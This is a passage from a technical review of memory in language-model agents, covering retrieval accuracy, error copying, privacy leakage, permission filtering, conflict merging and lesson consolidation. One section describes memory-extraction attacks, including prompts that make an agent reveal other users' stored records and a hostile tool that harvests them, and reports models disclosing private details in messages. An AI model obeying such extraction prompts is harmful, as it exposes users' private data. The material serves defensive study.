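Some developers advertise much higher numbers. *FluctlightDB* (2026) reports that the right chat session appears among the first eight results 97.6% of the time, but the model may still answer wrongly from those results.

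*MemRetriever* shows that an agent can retrieve the right records and still answer incorrectly. The embedding search put all the needed evidence into its top five results for 84.0% of questions, but the judge accepted only 77.2% of the answers. The search directed by DeepSeek-v4-Pro found all the evidence slightly less often, for 81.4% of questions, yet led to more correct answers. It also used an average of 355 tokens per question, compared with 472 for the embedding search. It probably led to better answers because it returned less irrelevant text, although the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

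Questions that draw on several sessions remain hard. The best system in Song and colleagues' comparison answered only 51.4% of them. By comparison, Zep answered 92.9% of questions about something the user had said in a single session. One missing record can spoil an answer that combines several. If a search finds each needed record 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all three records only 73% of the time when three are needed.

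Retrieving more records per query (a larger k) makes an agent less likely to miss relevant ones, but it adds irrelevant records and can return outdated versions alongside current ones. It also exposes more private information.

### Agents that copy recalled experiences

Many agents store finished tasks and recall similar ones as worked examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what happens when some of those examples are wrong. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

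- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It faced 2,392 tasks and recalled four past ones for each.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path. It faced 2,000 cases and recalled one.
- The CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic. It faced 1,200 cases and recalled three.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 example records. The researchers then varied which new records it kept. A "coarse" filter used a language model to judge each result, and a "strict" filter compared the result with the known correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. They also tested deleting records the agent had recalled several times with poor results on average, and deleting records it had rarely recalled lately.

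| What the agent keeps | EHRAgent accuracy | EHRAgent records at end | AgentDriver success | CIC-IoT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting records | 16.9% | 100 | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 2,411 | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Coarse filter | 31.4% | 1,881 | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Coarse filter, deletes records with poor results | 32.0% | 1,818 | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Strict filter | 38.9% | 1,012 | 50.9% | 63.3% |
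| Strict filter, deletes records with poor results | 42.7% | 784 | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Strict filter, both deletion rules | 42.9% | 248 | 49.8% | 63.5% |

Agents that kept every record did worse than agents that learned nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to how closely the agents follow experience. The more a new task resembled a recalled one, the more the new output resembled the old one. A wrong output therefore leads to more wrong outputs, which the agent also stores.

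To measure this spread of errors, the researchers gave AgentDriver the same recalled cases but replaced its stored outputs with the correct paths. Performance improved immediately. For the agent that kept everything, the gap between its performance with corrected records and with its own widened as the run went on. For the agent with the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 cases the agent did better with its own records than with the corrected ones. This suggests that the correct path isn't always the most useful example.

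Some records were poor examples even though their tasks looked similar to the new one. Deleting records by their results removes many of these. It also addresses the problem of the popular error, because every recall becomes a test that the record can fail. Deleting by frequency alone can't do this, since it protects whatever the agent recalls often. (The published formula for combining the rules requires a record to meet both conditions, but the combined stores are smaller than those from either rule alone, so the experiments apparently deleted records that met either one.)

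The strict filter needs the correct answer, which a working agent seldom has. The coarse filter is more realistic, but its results are mixed. It nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but left AgentDriver below its starting level, and using it to delete records lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's score by more than seven points. A program that runs tests on its own code has a good way to check its work, but an assistant that gives advice usually doesn't. The same copying occurred with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, though newer models may be less likely to copy bad examples.

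A user can reinforce an agent's error. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, found that replies based on memory often presuppose earlier information about the user. Users confirm it or leave it uncorrected, and the agent's guesses become recorded values. If the assistant says "since you're vegetarian" and Ana doesn't object, the next extraction has what looks like new evidence that she is. Correcting the guess also has a drawback, because it tells the agent the true value.

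### Extracting other people's records

Recall can also return a record to the wrong person. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an attacker who could only send ordinary requests to an agent. The targets were EHRAgent and the online shopping agent RAP, both running on GPT-4o with 200 stored requests from earlier users.

Each attacking prompt asked for the earlier examples in the agent's context and specified a form of output the agent could produce. RAP, a shopping agent, can only click and search, so its prompt told it to type the examples into the search box. GPT-4 wrote 30 variants of the prompt for each agent, which extracted 50 of the 200 stored requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP.

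The attacker's main difficulty was getting recall to return different records each time, because the model revealed almost every record that entered its context. Across the 30 prompts, EHRAgent recalled 55 different records and revealed 50 of them, while RAP recalled 27 and revealed 26.

An attacker who knows the scoring method can extract more records. With RAP's embedding search, adding a different product word to each of 50 prompts raised the number of records recalled from 35 to 84, although the agent revealed noticeably fewer. EHRAgent compared requests by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, which was easier to exploit than embeddings. A higher k also increased the losses. EHRAgent revealed 31 records from a store of 50 and 59 from a store of 500, so the study's conclusion that a larger store carries more risk is true of the number of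 records lost but not of the share.

Both agents kept all users' records in one store, and according to the study, separating users would limit the attack. But separation does not prevent every attack. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes one in which the victim's own agent calls a hostile external tool. The agent is allowed to recall its user's records, and the tool collects them. The attack extracted up to 80% of records with unlimited calls and 47% when the user triggered the tool only 20 times.

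### True records in the wrong message

An agent that writes to other people can leak private information without any attacker. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this using contextual integrity, a theory that defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of the situation. For example, it is appropriate to include someone's salary in a loan application but not in a note to an emergency room.

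In the study, models wrote messages for ten fictional people, each with about 147 personal details. Each person had about 46 writing tasks, such as a request to a landlord or a benefits update to an employer. GPT-5 labelled every detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task, answering in turn as a person who guards their privacy strictly, one who weighs risks and benefits, and one who is unconcerned about privacy. Only unanimous labels counted.

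| Model | Inappropriate details revealed at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In separate messages, the model told a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended and gave an employer the case number of a divorce.

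The first column of figures counts a detail as revealed if it appears in even one message where it doesn't belong, and the models wrote five versions for every task. The column therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 leaked something in a quarter of its messages. With a single version per task, GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. The measure suits an assistant that somebody uses for years, because one message is enough to tell a landlord about the licence, and the disclosure can't be undone.

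Mireshghallah and colleagues describe a trade-off between revealing too much and including too little. The table supports this only loosely, because GPT-5 included nearly as many necessary details as Qwen-3 32B with about a third of the violations. The trade-off was clearer within GPT-5 itself, which left out necessary details along with inappropriate ones when prompted to be more cautious.

Kaneko and colleagues had more success with an instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes. It reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the gain in quality. It probably worked better because a chat assistant can follow a blanket rule against mentioning attributes, whereas a letter to a loan officer has to include some and omit others.

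*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the benchmark for its main experiments because many of the benchmark's memories make sense only when read together and a large share of its labels are empty. The empty labels are at least partly deliberate, because the benchmark leaves disputed details unscored. By its own averages, these make up about 56 of the 147 details in a task. The benchmark is also limited because its people are fictional and the newest models tested date from 2025.

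The models in this test received all of a person's memories at once, and GPT-5 revealed more as the number of inappropriate memories grew. Selecting records by relevance might therefore help, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because GPT-5 usually identified the right subject and then shared too much about it. For example, it told a financial aid office details of the person's finances that the request didn't need, and a relevance score would rank those details highly too.

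*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents with memory committed more violations than agents without it, even with no attacker, and that the violation rate rose with longer exposure. Among design choices, retrieval breadth and degree of summarization were most closely associated with the increase. A small monitor that examined what the agent had retrieved could predict a large share of the violations before the model wrote anything.

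### Why access limits come before the search

If recall returns everything relevant, a prompt instruction not to reveal other people's records is a weak safeguard. The extraction study shows that the instruction and the attacker's request end up in the same context, where the model may follow the request instead. Filtering the finished answer comes too late, because the model has already processed the record and may have acted on it or paraphrased it.

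Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes deciding which records to admit before the model runs. Every record carries its audience A, the set of people present when the agent recorded it. The system admits a record only if everyone in V, the set of people who can see the current conversation, is also in A (V ⊆ A).

Suppose Ana told her assistant about her medicine in private and announced her move in a group chat with Ben and Carla. The audience of the medicine record, r4, is {Ana}, and the audience of the move record, r3, is {Ana, Ben, Carla}. In a later chat between Ana and Ben, the assistant can recall r3 but not r4. If David joins, it can't recall r3 either. When the system can't tell who is present, it assumes that anyone might be and recalls only public records. A store that only separates records by user would treat r3 and r4 the same, because both belong to Ana.

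The order also affects quality. If the system takes the top three records and then removes two that Ben may not see, the model gets only one, even when other permitted records were available. Applying the permission filter inside the search lets permitted records fill all three places. The search should also return the same "not found" for forbidden and absent records, so that Ben cannot learn that a record exists by asking for it.

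Derived records are harder to handle. The summary s1 combines r3 with r4, and a system cannot check a summary's sources without its lineage. Liu shows summaries that lack lineage only to the agent's owner. With complete lineage, a system could instead limit s1 to people who may see all of its sources, which here still means only Ana.

In tests on 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden record entered the context. This confirms only that the software follows the rule, which is a simple comparison of sets and doesn't rely on a model's judgment. The rule blocks too much, because David can't get r3 from the assistant even if Ana has since told him about the move herself. But a firm limit seems worth that drawback where several people share one store. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for that setting, found current designs brittle even when they do well on ordinary recall tests.

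The audience rule doesn't determine what belongs in a message. When Ana asks her assistant to write to her landlord, she is the only person in the conversation, so r4 passes the check and the model may put it in the letter. Counting the landlord as present would keep r4 out, but it would also exclude the income figure that Ana gave in private and wants in the letter.

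## Merging records that conflict

If a store holds r1 (Lisbon), r2 (Berlin) and r3 (Porto), recall has to find the right city for Ana's parcel. A merge can settle the question earlier, when the new record arrives. The system first decides whether the records describe the same fact (the same-fact decision). If they do but disagree, it then decides what to keep.

### Recognising two versions of one fact

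Many systems first look for similar stored records, as Mem0's older update step did. *PSD* (Suhail, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure in Memora, which excludes stored records below a similarity threshold before a language model decides whether one of the rest is about the same thing as the new record.

Similarity helps find candidates for merging, but it can't distinguish a contradiction from a restatement. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared 98 labelled pairs of statements. Contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the original statement, and restatements averaged 0.80. A contradiction can be a tiny edit, such as changing "port 8000" to "port 8080", whereas a restatement can change most of the sentence. No similarity threshold identified restatements with more than 67% precision. The sample is small, with 22 contradictions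 and 32 restatements, and Yadav develops a memory product that uses a different method.

That product, MemStrata, reduces a statement to a subject, a relation and an object. It treats two statements with the same subject and relation as describing the same fact, whatever their embeddings. If the objects differ, the newer statement supersedes the older one. r1 becomes (Ana, lives in, Lisbon) and r3 becomes (Ana, lives in, Porto), so r3 supersedes r1. In four tests on changing software facts, such as function names and version numbers, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 95–100% of questions correctly with this rule and 20–47% with embedding search. When the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value in 15–40% of cases with plain embedding search and in at most 3% with the rule.

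The test statements all followed simple templates, and Yadav acknowledges that extracting facts from messier prose is the limiting factor. The rule also assumes that a relation has one value at a time, but "Ana speaks Portuguese" and "Ana speaks German" have the same subject and relation, and both are true. The rule's result for r1 and r2 depends on whether the extraction step distinguishes "lives in" from "is in".

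### Four reasons why records disagree

Once the system has matched two records, the right result depends on why they disagree.

| Why they disagree | Example | What should stand |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Ana lived in Lisbon (r1), then moved to Porto (r3) | Porto now, Lisbon for the earlier period |
| One report was wrong | The assistant stored "Lisbon", but Ana had said "Leiria" | Leiria for the whole period |
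| Both hold in different scopes | Ana lives in Lisbon (r1) and is in Berlin this week (r2) | Both, each with its scope |
| The evidence can't decide | Ben and Carla give different dates for Ana's move | Both, as a disputed point |

Ana's home and her current location are really separate facts, so a good same-fact decision would never match r1 with r2. The problem arises when a record has lost its scope, as "Ana is in Berlin" has. (r2 also lapses at the end of the week with no successor, so no merge will retire it.)

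Belief-revision theory, a branch of logic, has separate operations for correcting beliefs and for recording a change in the world. In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson defined revision, now usually understood as the operation for new information about a world that hasn't changed. Revision adds the new statement and removes only as much of the old beliefs as consistency requires. In *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (1991), Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that news of a change needs a different operation, which they called update.

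Suppose the assistant knows that exactly one of Ana and her brother Rui lives in Porto, but not which. It then learns that Ana lives there. If nothing has changed, the assistant can conclude that Rui lives elsewhere. If Ana has just moved there, it can't, because Rui may already have been living there. The first case calls for revision, which accepts the new statement and keeps the situation that best fits the old beliefs as a whole. The second calls for update, which takes each situation the old beliefs allowed, changes it as little as possible to make the new statement true, and keeps all the results.

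An agent that always prefers the newest record treats every conflict as a change, even when the older record was a mistake. After the Leiria correction, its history would wrongly show that Ana lived in Lisbon until the correction was made.

Revision and update both give priority to the new statement. *Merging Information Under Constraints* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2002) deals with sources of equal standing and uses "merging" only for this case, whereas an agent merging records may need any of the three operations. The merged result must satisfy fixed constraints, such as that Ana moved on only one date, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the sources taken together. Some of the paper's operators follow the majority, while others avoid results too far from any one source. If Ben and Carla are equally reliable and give different dates, neither kind of operator can choose between the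 dates, so the merged result is only that Ana moved on one of the two.

### Overwriting a record or marking it invalid

The simplest way to apply a change is to overwrite r1 with r3. This saves space, but the store no longer contains where Ana lived in April, and nobody can repair a mistaken merge. Graphiti, the open-source engine of the memory system Zep, keeps the old record but marks it as no longer valid. According to the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), Graphiti tracks both when a fact was true and when the system recorded it, as *LEDGER* does.

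Suppose Ana says on 2 June that she moved on 20 May. A store with two full time lines would then contain:

| Home | True from | True until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 3 March | open | 3 March | 2 June |
| Lisbon | 3 March | 20 May | 2 June | open |
| Porto | 20 May | open | 2 June | open |

The store can now show both where Ana lived on 25 May and where the assistant thought she lived that day. She lived in Porto, but the assistant still had Lisbon on record, which would explain a parcel it sent there. For the Leiria correction, the system would close the first Lisbon row without adding a second, because Ana never lived in Lisbon.

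Databases have long supported this scheme, and it has been part of the SQL standard since 2011, but few applications use it. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agent memory by giving each memory a permanent identity and a separate entry for every version. Links to other memories attach to the identity, so they don't need to be rewritten when the content changes.

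Some designs lose part of the benefit by using a simpler rule, such as the one in *ElephantBroker* (2026), which ends the old fact when the new one enters the store. The store would then record that Ana lived in Lisbon until 2 June and give the wrong city for 25 May. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes another option, a system called APEX-MEM that only adds records and waits until a question arrives to resolve changes.

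### What outdated records do to answers

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) is the most thorough test of these choices. It uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or the head of a government, with dates from Wikidata. Murshed tuned the methods on 424 of these facts and tested them on the other 468. The test facts are added to the memory as 995 statements in chronological order. Each question names the subject but not the value, as in "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?", so the old and new statements match it about equally well.

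Two language models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, then answered the questions using the top five results. Without any records, they answered only 8.8% and 24.4% correctly, so they mostly relied on what the memory returned. The table shows their accuracy when the prompt contained no dates.

| Policy | Current version first | Old and new both in top five | Qwen2.5 correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
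| Embedding search, keeps everything | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| The same, re-ranked by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Overwrites above a similarity threshold | 85.9% | 13.7% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Overwrites if the full name matches | 97.2% | 0% | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Looks up the name in the question, keeps everything | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Looks up the name in the question, overwrites | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

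Embedding search returned an outdated version first on 53.0% of questions. Re-ranking the two best hits by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but only 53.3% of the time for the 45 facts with three or more versions. The old version usually stays in the context after re-ranking, and Qwen2.5 answered worse than it did without re-ranking.

The policies in the last two rows of the table returned the same statement first for all 468 questions. They differ only in whether outdated versions fill some of the remaining places, so this caused the difference in accuracy, which was 65.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 29.5 points for GLM-4.6. A test that checks only the first result would score the two policies equally.

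Murshed confirmed the effect with contexts written to test it. Given only the current statement, Qwen2.5 was right 99.1% of the time. Adding an outdated statement before the current one reduced its accuracy to 85.0%, and adding it after the current one reduced accuracy to 31.4%, apparently because the model tends to answer with whichever statement came last. GLM-4.6's accuracy fell to about 60% in either order.

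Adding the year to each statement in the prompt nearly removes the problem. With the year added, Qwen2.5 was 98.3% accurate under both policies, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% and 97.2%. For a system with reliable dates, this takes much less work than merging. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may handle undated contradictions better.

### Matching records when names vary

Those results depend on statements that repeat the subject's full name. People usually give the full name once and then shorten it. When Murshed replaced later mentions with shorter forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", every matching method performed worse.

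| How the system matches records | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short names | Facts split over several records, short names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% | 89.3% |
| Approximate spelling match with the list | 96.8% | 71.4% | 13.2% |
| List of names with all short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% | 6.6% |
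| GLM-4.6 decides | 84.6% | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% | 0% |

The language model did badly, even though the right candidate was usually among the four records it was given (97.0% of the time with full names and 86.1% with short names). It rarely mistook one fact for another, but it often failed to merge two versions of the same fact. It had no list of names, and Murshed tried only one model and one prompt, so a better setup could probably improve the results.

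Applying the same approximate spelling match to the question as well raised the share of correct first results from 71.4% to 83.1%. This needs no extra model calls, but it assumes that the question contains the full name. Matching is also easier when the list contains only the subjects of the 468 facts, and accuracy fell when the list covered thousands of other names.

The test set has a larger limitation for personal memory. Its 468 facts concern 467 subjects, so recognising the subject is almost enough to decide whether two statements describe the same fact. An assistant may hold hundreds of records about Ana, and merging them by name would combine her address with her medicine. The hard part is recognising which relation each statement describes. Murshed's results are therefore more informative about an agent that follows many people or companies than about one that serves a single user.

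The matching method also affects the choice between overwriting records and marking them invalid. With good matching, the two approaches were equally accurate, and keeping the old records took about twice the space (995 records instead of 467). With the similarity threshold, marking records invalid was slightly less accurate, at 82.1% against 85.9%. But it makes mistaken merges reversible, and mistakes are common with short names. Even the list with all short forms produced 25 records that mixed statements about different facts. Text records are small, so being able to undo a merge seems well worth the extra space.

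### Which record counts as newest

The "newest" record can mean the one with the latest date or the one that arrived last. Suppose an assistant has stored Ana's Porto address and then imports an older email that gives her Lisbon address. A system that keeps whichever record arrived last will replace Porto with Lisbon.

Murshed simulated such late reports by making an outdated statement arrive last for half of the facts. The score for overwriting after an exact name match fell from 97.2% to 48.6%. Each context held only the wrong record, with no contradiction that might have alerted the model. Overwriting only when the new statement had a later date kept the score at 97.2%, but it fell to 48.8% when Murshed shuffled the dates. A developer therefore has to know whether to trust the order of arrival or the order of the dates, and if both are wrong, no policy can recover the answer.

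### How existing systems handle a changed fact

Murshed also tested three memory systems and his own reconstruction of a published method called ERASE on 150 of the facts. Each uses a language model to make its memory decisions. The table names that model in every row except those for Mem0 and Graphiti, which used Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 also answered all the questions, again without dates.

| System | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
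|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, keeps everything | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0, newer release that only adds | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Mem0, older release that updates and deletes | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid records first | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem with Qwen2.5 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE with Qwen2.5 | 86.7% | 80.7% |
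| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Graphiti's problem was in recall. It correctly marked most outdated records as invalid, with 157 invalidations for 179 changes, but its default search ignores those marks. It ranked an invalid record above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. Graphiti has a validity filter, so a developer who knows about it can avoid most of the loss.

The older Mem0 release could update memories, a feature Mem0 has since withdrawn, but it sometimes labelled a memory as updated without changing its text. The labels therefore made updating look more effective than it was. The current version of a memory came first 91.3% of the time when judged by label, but only 57.3% of the time when judged by text.

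LangMem did worse with the stronger model, GLM-4.6, which rewrote short statements into career histories that mixed old and new values. It also added facts from its training, including a cycling team that no statement had mentioned. A derived record can therefore contain claims with no source in the store.

ERASE fetches the five stored facts closest to a new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6, it came close to perfect matching. With Qwen2.5, it also deleted facts about people the new statement didn't concern. No version of 13.3% of the facts appeared in the results.

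These comparisons use few facts and simple sentences, and they exclude ambiguous updates and explicit corrections. They test the case in which the world changed but leave the other three largely untested.

### Three copies of one claim

A merge can also go wrong when records agree. Suppose Ben mentions that Ana has changed jobs. The assistant stores his message, extracts a fact from it and copies the fact into a profile. There are now three matching records, all based on Ben's one statement.

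The effect on certainty is easy to calculate. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. With even odds at the start and a ratio of 3 for Ben's statement:

- One statement gives odds of 1 × 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.
- Three records, treated as independent, give odds of 1 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is about 96%.

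The second and third records should have a ratio of 1, because the assistant would have made them from Ben's message whether or not it was true. The correct probability is still 75%.

Majority rules have the same weakness. Under Konieczny and Pino Pérez's majority operators, a view wins if enough sources repeat it, so copies can outvote a better-supported view. An agent that uses a language model to merge records may not calculate odds, but it can still treat three matching records as confirmation.

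Lineage provides a partial solution. If the system traces each record back to its raw records and counts only those, Ben's claim counts once. But if Carla repeats what Ben told her, her message counts as a new raw record, and only its content could reveal that she has no knowledge of her own.

### Conflicts with no right answer in the store

Sometimes no merging rule can find the right answer, because the store doesn't contain it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built a benchmark of 541 such conflicts, called TANGLE, around 40 fictional people. The conflicts fall into three types:

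- In 193, the right answer depends on a context that the user's request leaves out. For example, the fastest way to reach a colleague is different while he is working on a deployment.
- In 121, the person's behaviour keeps changing back and forth, as with a sleep schedule that never settles.
- In 227, sources disagree and nobody has established which one has authority. For example, a written insurance policy asks for certain documents, and somebody reports a verbal exception.

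Five models received all the relevant memories plus six others on similar subjects. Two judge models gave each reply up to four points for each of five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. The best model averaged below 15 out of 20. Scores averaged about 15 when context was missing, 12 when sources disagreed, and 10 to 11 when behaviour changed.

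Models were better at describing a conflict than at acting on it. When a person's behaviour changed, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but at most 1.03 for suitable confidence and 0.69 for asking questions. They accurately recounted how often the person's plans had failed, then recommended another fixed plan.

The scores are approximate. Two human annotators agreed within one point on 85.8% of them, but on a scale from 0 to 4, two people scoring at random would agree that closely 52% of the time. The scale also gives higher scores for asking questions, which users may find annoying when little depends on the answer.

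A model can only detect a conflict that the memory system kept. Yang and colleagues had four systems build memories from conversations containing the same conflicts, and measured how often those memories preserved the complete conflict.

| Memory system | Complete conflict still visible |
|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-Mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

MemOS came last here but extracted the most facts in *HaluMem*. A system can apparently store many facts and still lose the connections between them. If the system keeps the written insurance policy and drops the verbal exception, the model will give a coherent answer with no sign that another source disagrees.

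Yang and colleagues also tested fixed rules that take the latest value, the majority value or the value from a preferred source. These rules always produce an answer, even though the evidence doesn't support one. Under the majority rule, values tied in 28.0% of the context conflicts, and the margin was at most one record in 71.5%. Searching for statements with openly opposed wording found only 18.1% of the conflicts.

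In their alternative, the model first identifies what is uncertain and chooses one of six actions, then writes a reply that follows this choice. It can commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, postpone, or suggest a trial that the user can reverse. The model is told to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would be serious. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o improved with this procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's actions suited the evidence better, but its replies covered less of what the user needed, so it gained little overall. The procedure also needs a second generation step for every reply, so it makes most sense when the unresolved point would change what the agent does.

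### Records that hold several weighted hypotheses

A store can also preserve uncertainty by keeping conflicting explanations. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service time out several times. If the agent stores only "the service has failed", it stops trying and never learns that the fault was temporary. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both the explanation that the service has failed and the explanation that the fault is temporary. It assigns each a weight and gives the model both when it recalls the record.

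A new hypothesis starts with a weight between 0.7 and 0.9. When further evidence of strength Δ supports it, its weight p becomes

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

with a maximum of 0.99. If evidence supports a rival hypothesis instead, the weight drops to 0.25. The weights of rivals don't have to add up to 1, and Δ is a language model's estimate. Liao and colleagues describe the results as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

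BeliefMem was tested on LoCoMo and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The tests also covered a version that kept only the most likely conclusion and one that kept all hypotheses but hid their weights. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Version | LoCoMo, F1 with GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
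| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| All hypotheses, weights hidden | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| Only the most likely conclusion | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| Mem0, as Liao and colleagues ran it | 35.2 | 39.8% |

The drop in BeliefMem's LoCoMo score from 42.4 to 22.6 when it keeps only one conclusion per record probably overstates the value of keeping alternatives. Mem0 also stores one conclusion per record, yet it scored 35.2, or 41.0 by its developers' figures. The reduced BeliefMem was therefore a weak example of single-conclusion memory, and the full version's lead over Mem0 on LoCoMo may be small, though its lead on ALFWorld is much larger.

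A test of error correction supports the idea more directly. It started with 102 cases in which a badly wrong conclusion ranked high in memory, then added a random mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem ranked the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that kept a single conclusion.

Extra hypotheses take up space in the store and in the prompt. BeliefMem keeps earlier versions of each hypothesis and limits recall to four hypotheses per attribute. It used fewer tokens per answer than the main competing systems, but Liao and colleagues note that writing and merging use more resources than in a simpler memory.

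Another weakness is in the update rules, which reduce a weight to 0.25 after one contrary observation, no matter how much evidence supported it. If Ana has said 20 times that she lives in Lisbon and the system files "Ana is in Berlin" under the same attribute, Berlin immediately outweighs Lisbon. The agent still sees Lisbon, though, which it wouldn't if Berlin had overwritten it.

Copied evidence may be the more serious problem. The published method doesn't check whether new evidence repeats old evidence, and the experiments didn't test for this. Under the formula, two copies of the same claim, each with a strength of 0.7, raise a hypothesis from 0.7 to 0.97.

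## What repeated merging does to an agent's knowledge

Agents also merge records that don't conflict, to learn from them. Consolidation merges many records of experience into a general summary or lesson. The agent rewrites its lessons as more experiences arrive, so a single lesson may go through dozens of merges.

### From experiences to lessons

Suppose Ana's assistant sends three parcels abroad. The courier returns the first because the label lacks the recipient's phone number. The assistant adds a number to the other two labels, and both parcels arrive. It then writes a lesson from the three records: "For parcels leaving Portugal, put the recipient's phone number on the label." The lesson is shorter than the records and covers countries the assistant has never sent a parcel to.

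A month later, a domestic parcel comes back because its postcode is missing. The assistant could add a second lesson or rewrite the first as "Check that parcel labels are complete," which covers both cases. The new version is true but no longer mentions phone numbers. If the assistant discarded the original records after the first merge, it can't recover that detail from the store.

An agent can consolidate its records in one pass, with a model reading them all together, or as a stream, with the model updating the lessons after each new record or small batch. Streaming suits an agent in continuous use because its experience arrives gradually. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that many recent systems update their lessons after every interaction and assume that an update is harmless at worst. The paper's experiments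 contradict this assumption.

### How small losses add up

If each rewrite keeps a detail with probability p, and the losses are independent, the detail survives n rewrites with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.98, the chance of survival is 82% after 10 rewrites, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100. The value 0.98 is hypothetical, but it shows how a long series of rewrites can lose most details even when each rewrite looks nearly perfect.

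Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of erosion when they had GPT-5-mini rewrite its memory 50 times in a row, giving it the same puzzle, "recolor the largest object", each time. The first version of the lesson mentioned "max size", but the fiftieth referred only to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell that the attribute was size.

An agent can also lose knowledge all at once. In a run on ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, one update replaced 50 lessons totalling about 48,500 characters with a single lesson of under 2,000. Three models that used this memory completed 35, 36 and 37 of 48 test tasks before the update, and 29, 26 and 24 after it.

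Losses compound because each rewrite starts from the previous version. If the system instead writes the lesson afresh from the raw records each time, every detail has the same 98% chance of appearing in the latest version, however many came before. This takes more computation and works only if the agent has kept the raw records.

### Forgetting how to solve solved puzzles

Zhang and colleagues' main test uses coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test. Each puzzle shows pairs of grids, one before a change and one after, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change to new grids. The puzzles fall into six families according to which objects the program must select, such as the largest object, objects of one colour, or objects inside a frame.

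In one experiment, GPT-5.4 reviewed 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory. It went through them one at a time, with the correct solutions available, and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) when it used those lessons. When it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved all or nearly all of the puzzles (18 of 19, according to the appendix). All the solutions were correct, so errors in them can't explain the drop.

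The paper is inconsistent about the size of this drop. The abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles GPT-5.4 failed, but the body gives it as the model's accuracy after the drop, and the introduction gives a failure rate of 46%. The count of 10 out of 19 fits the body, so the abstract probably mislabels the accuracy as the failure rate.

Over ten runs, the model averaged 55.8% with streamed lessons and 70.0% with one-pass lessons, a gap of about 14 points instead of 42. One-pass consolidation also fell well short of the 100% starting figure. That figure is inflated, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and it may have solved some of them by luck.

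A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a better baseline. The model had solved each of these at least half the time without memory.
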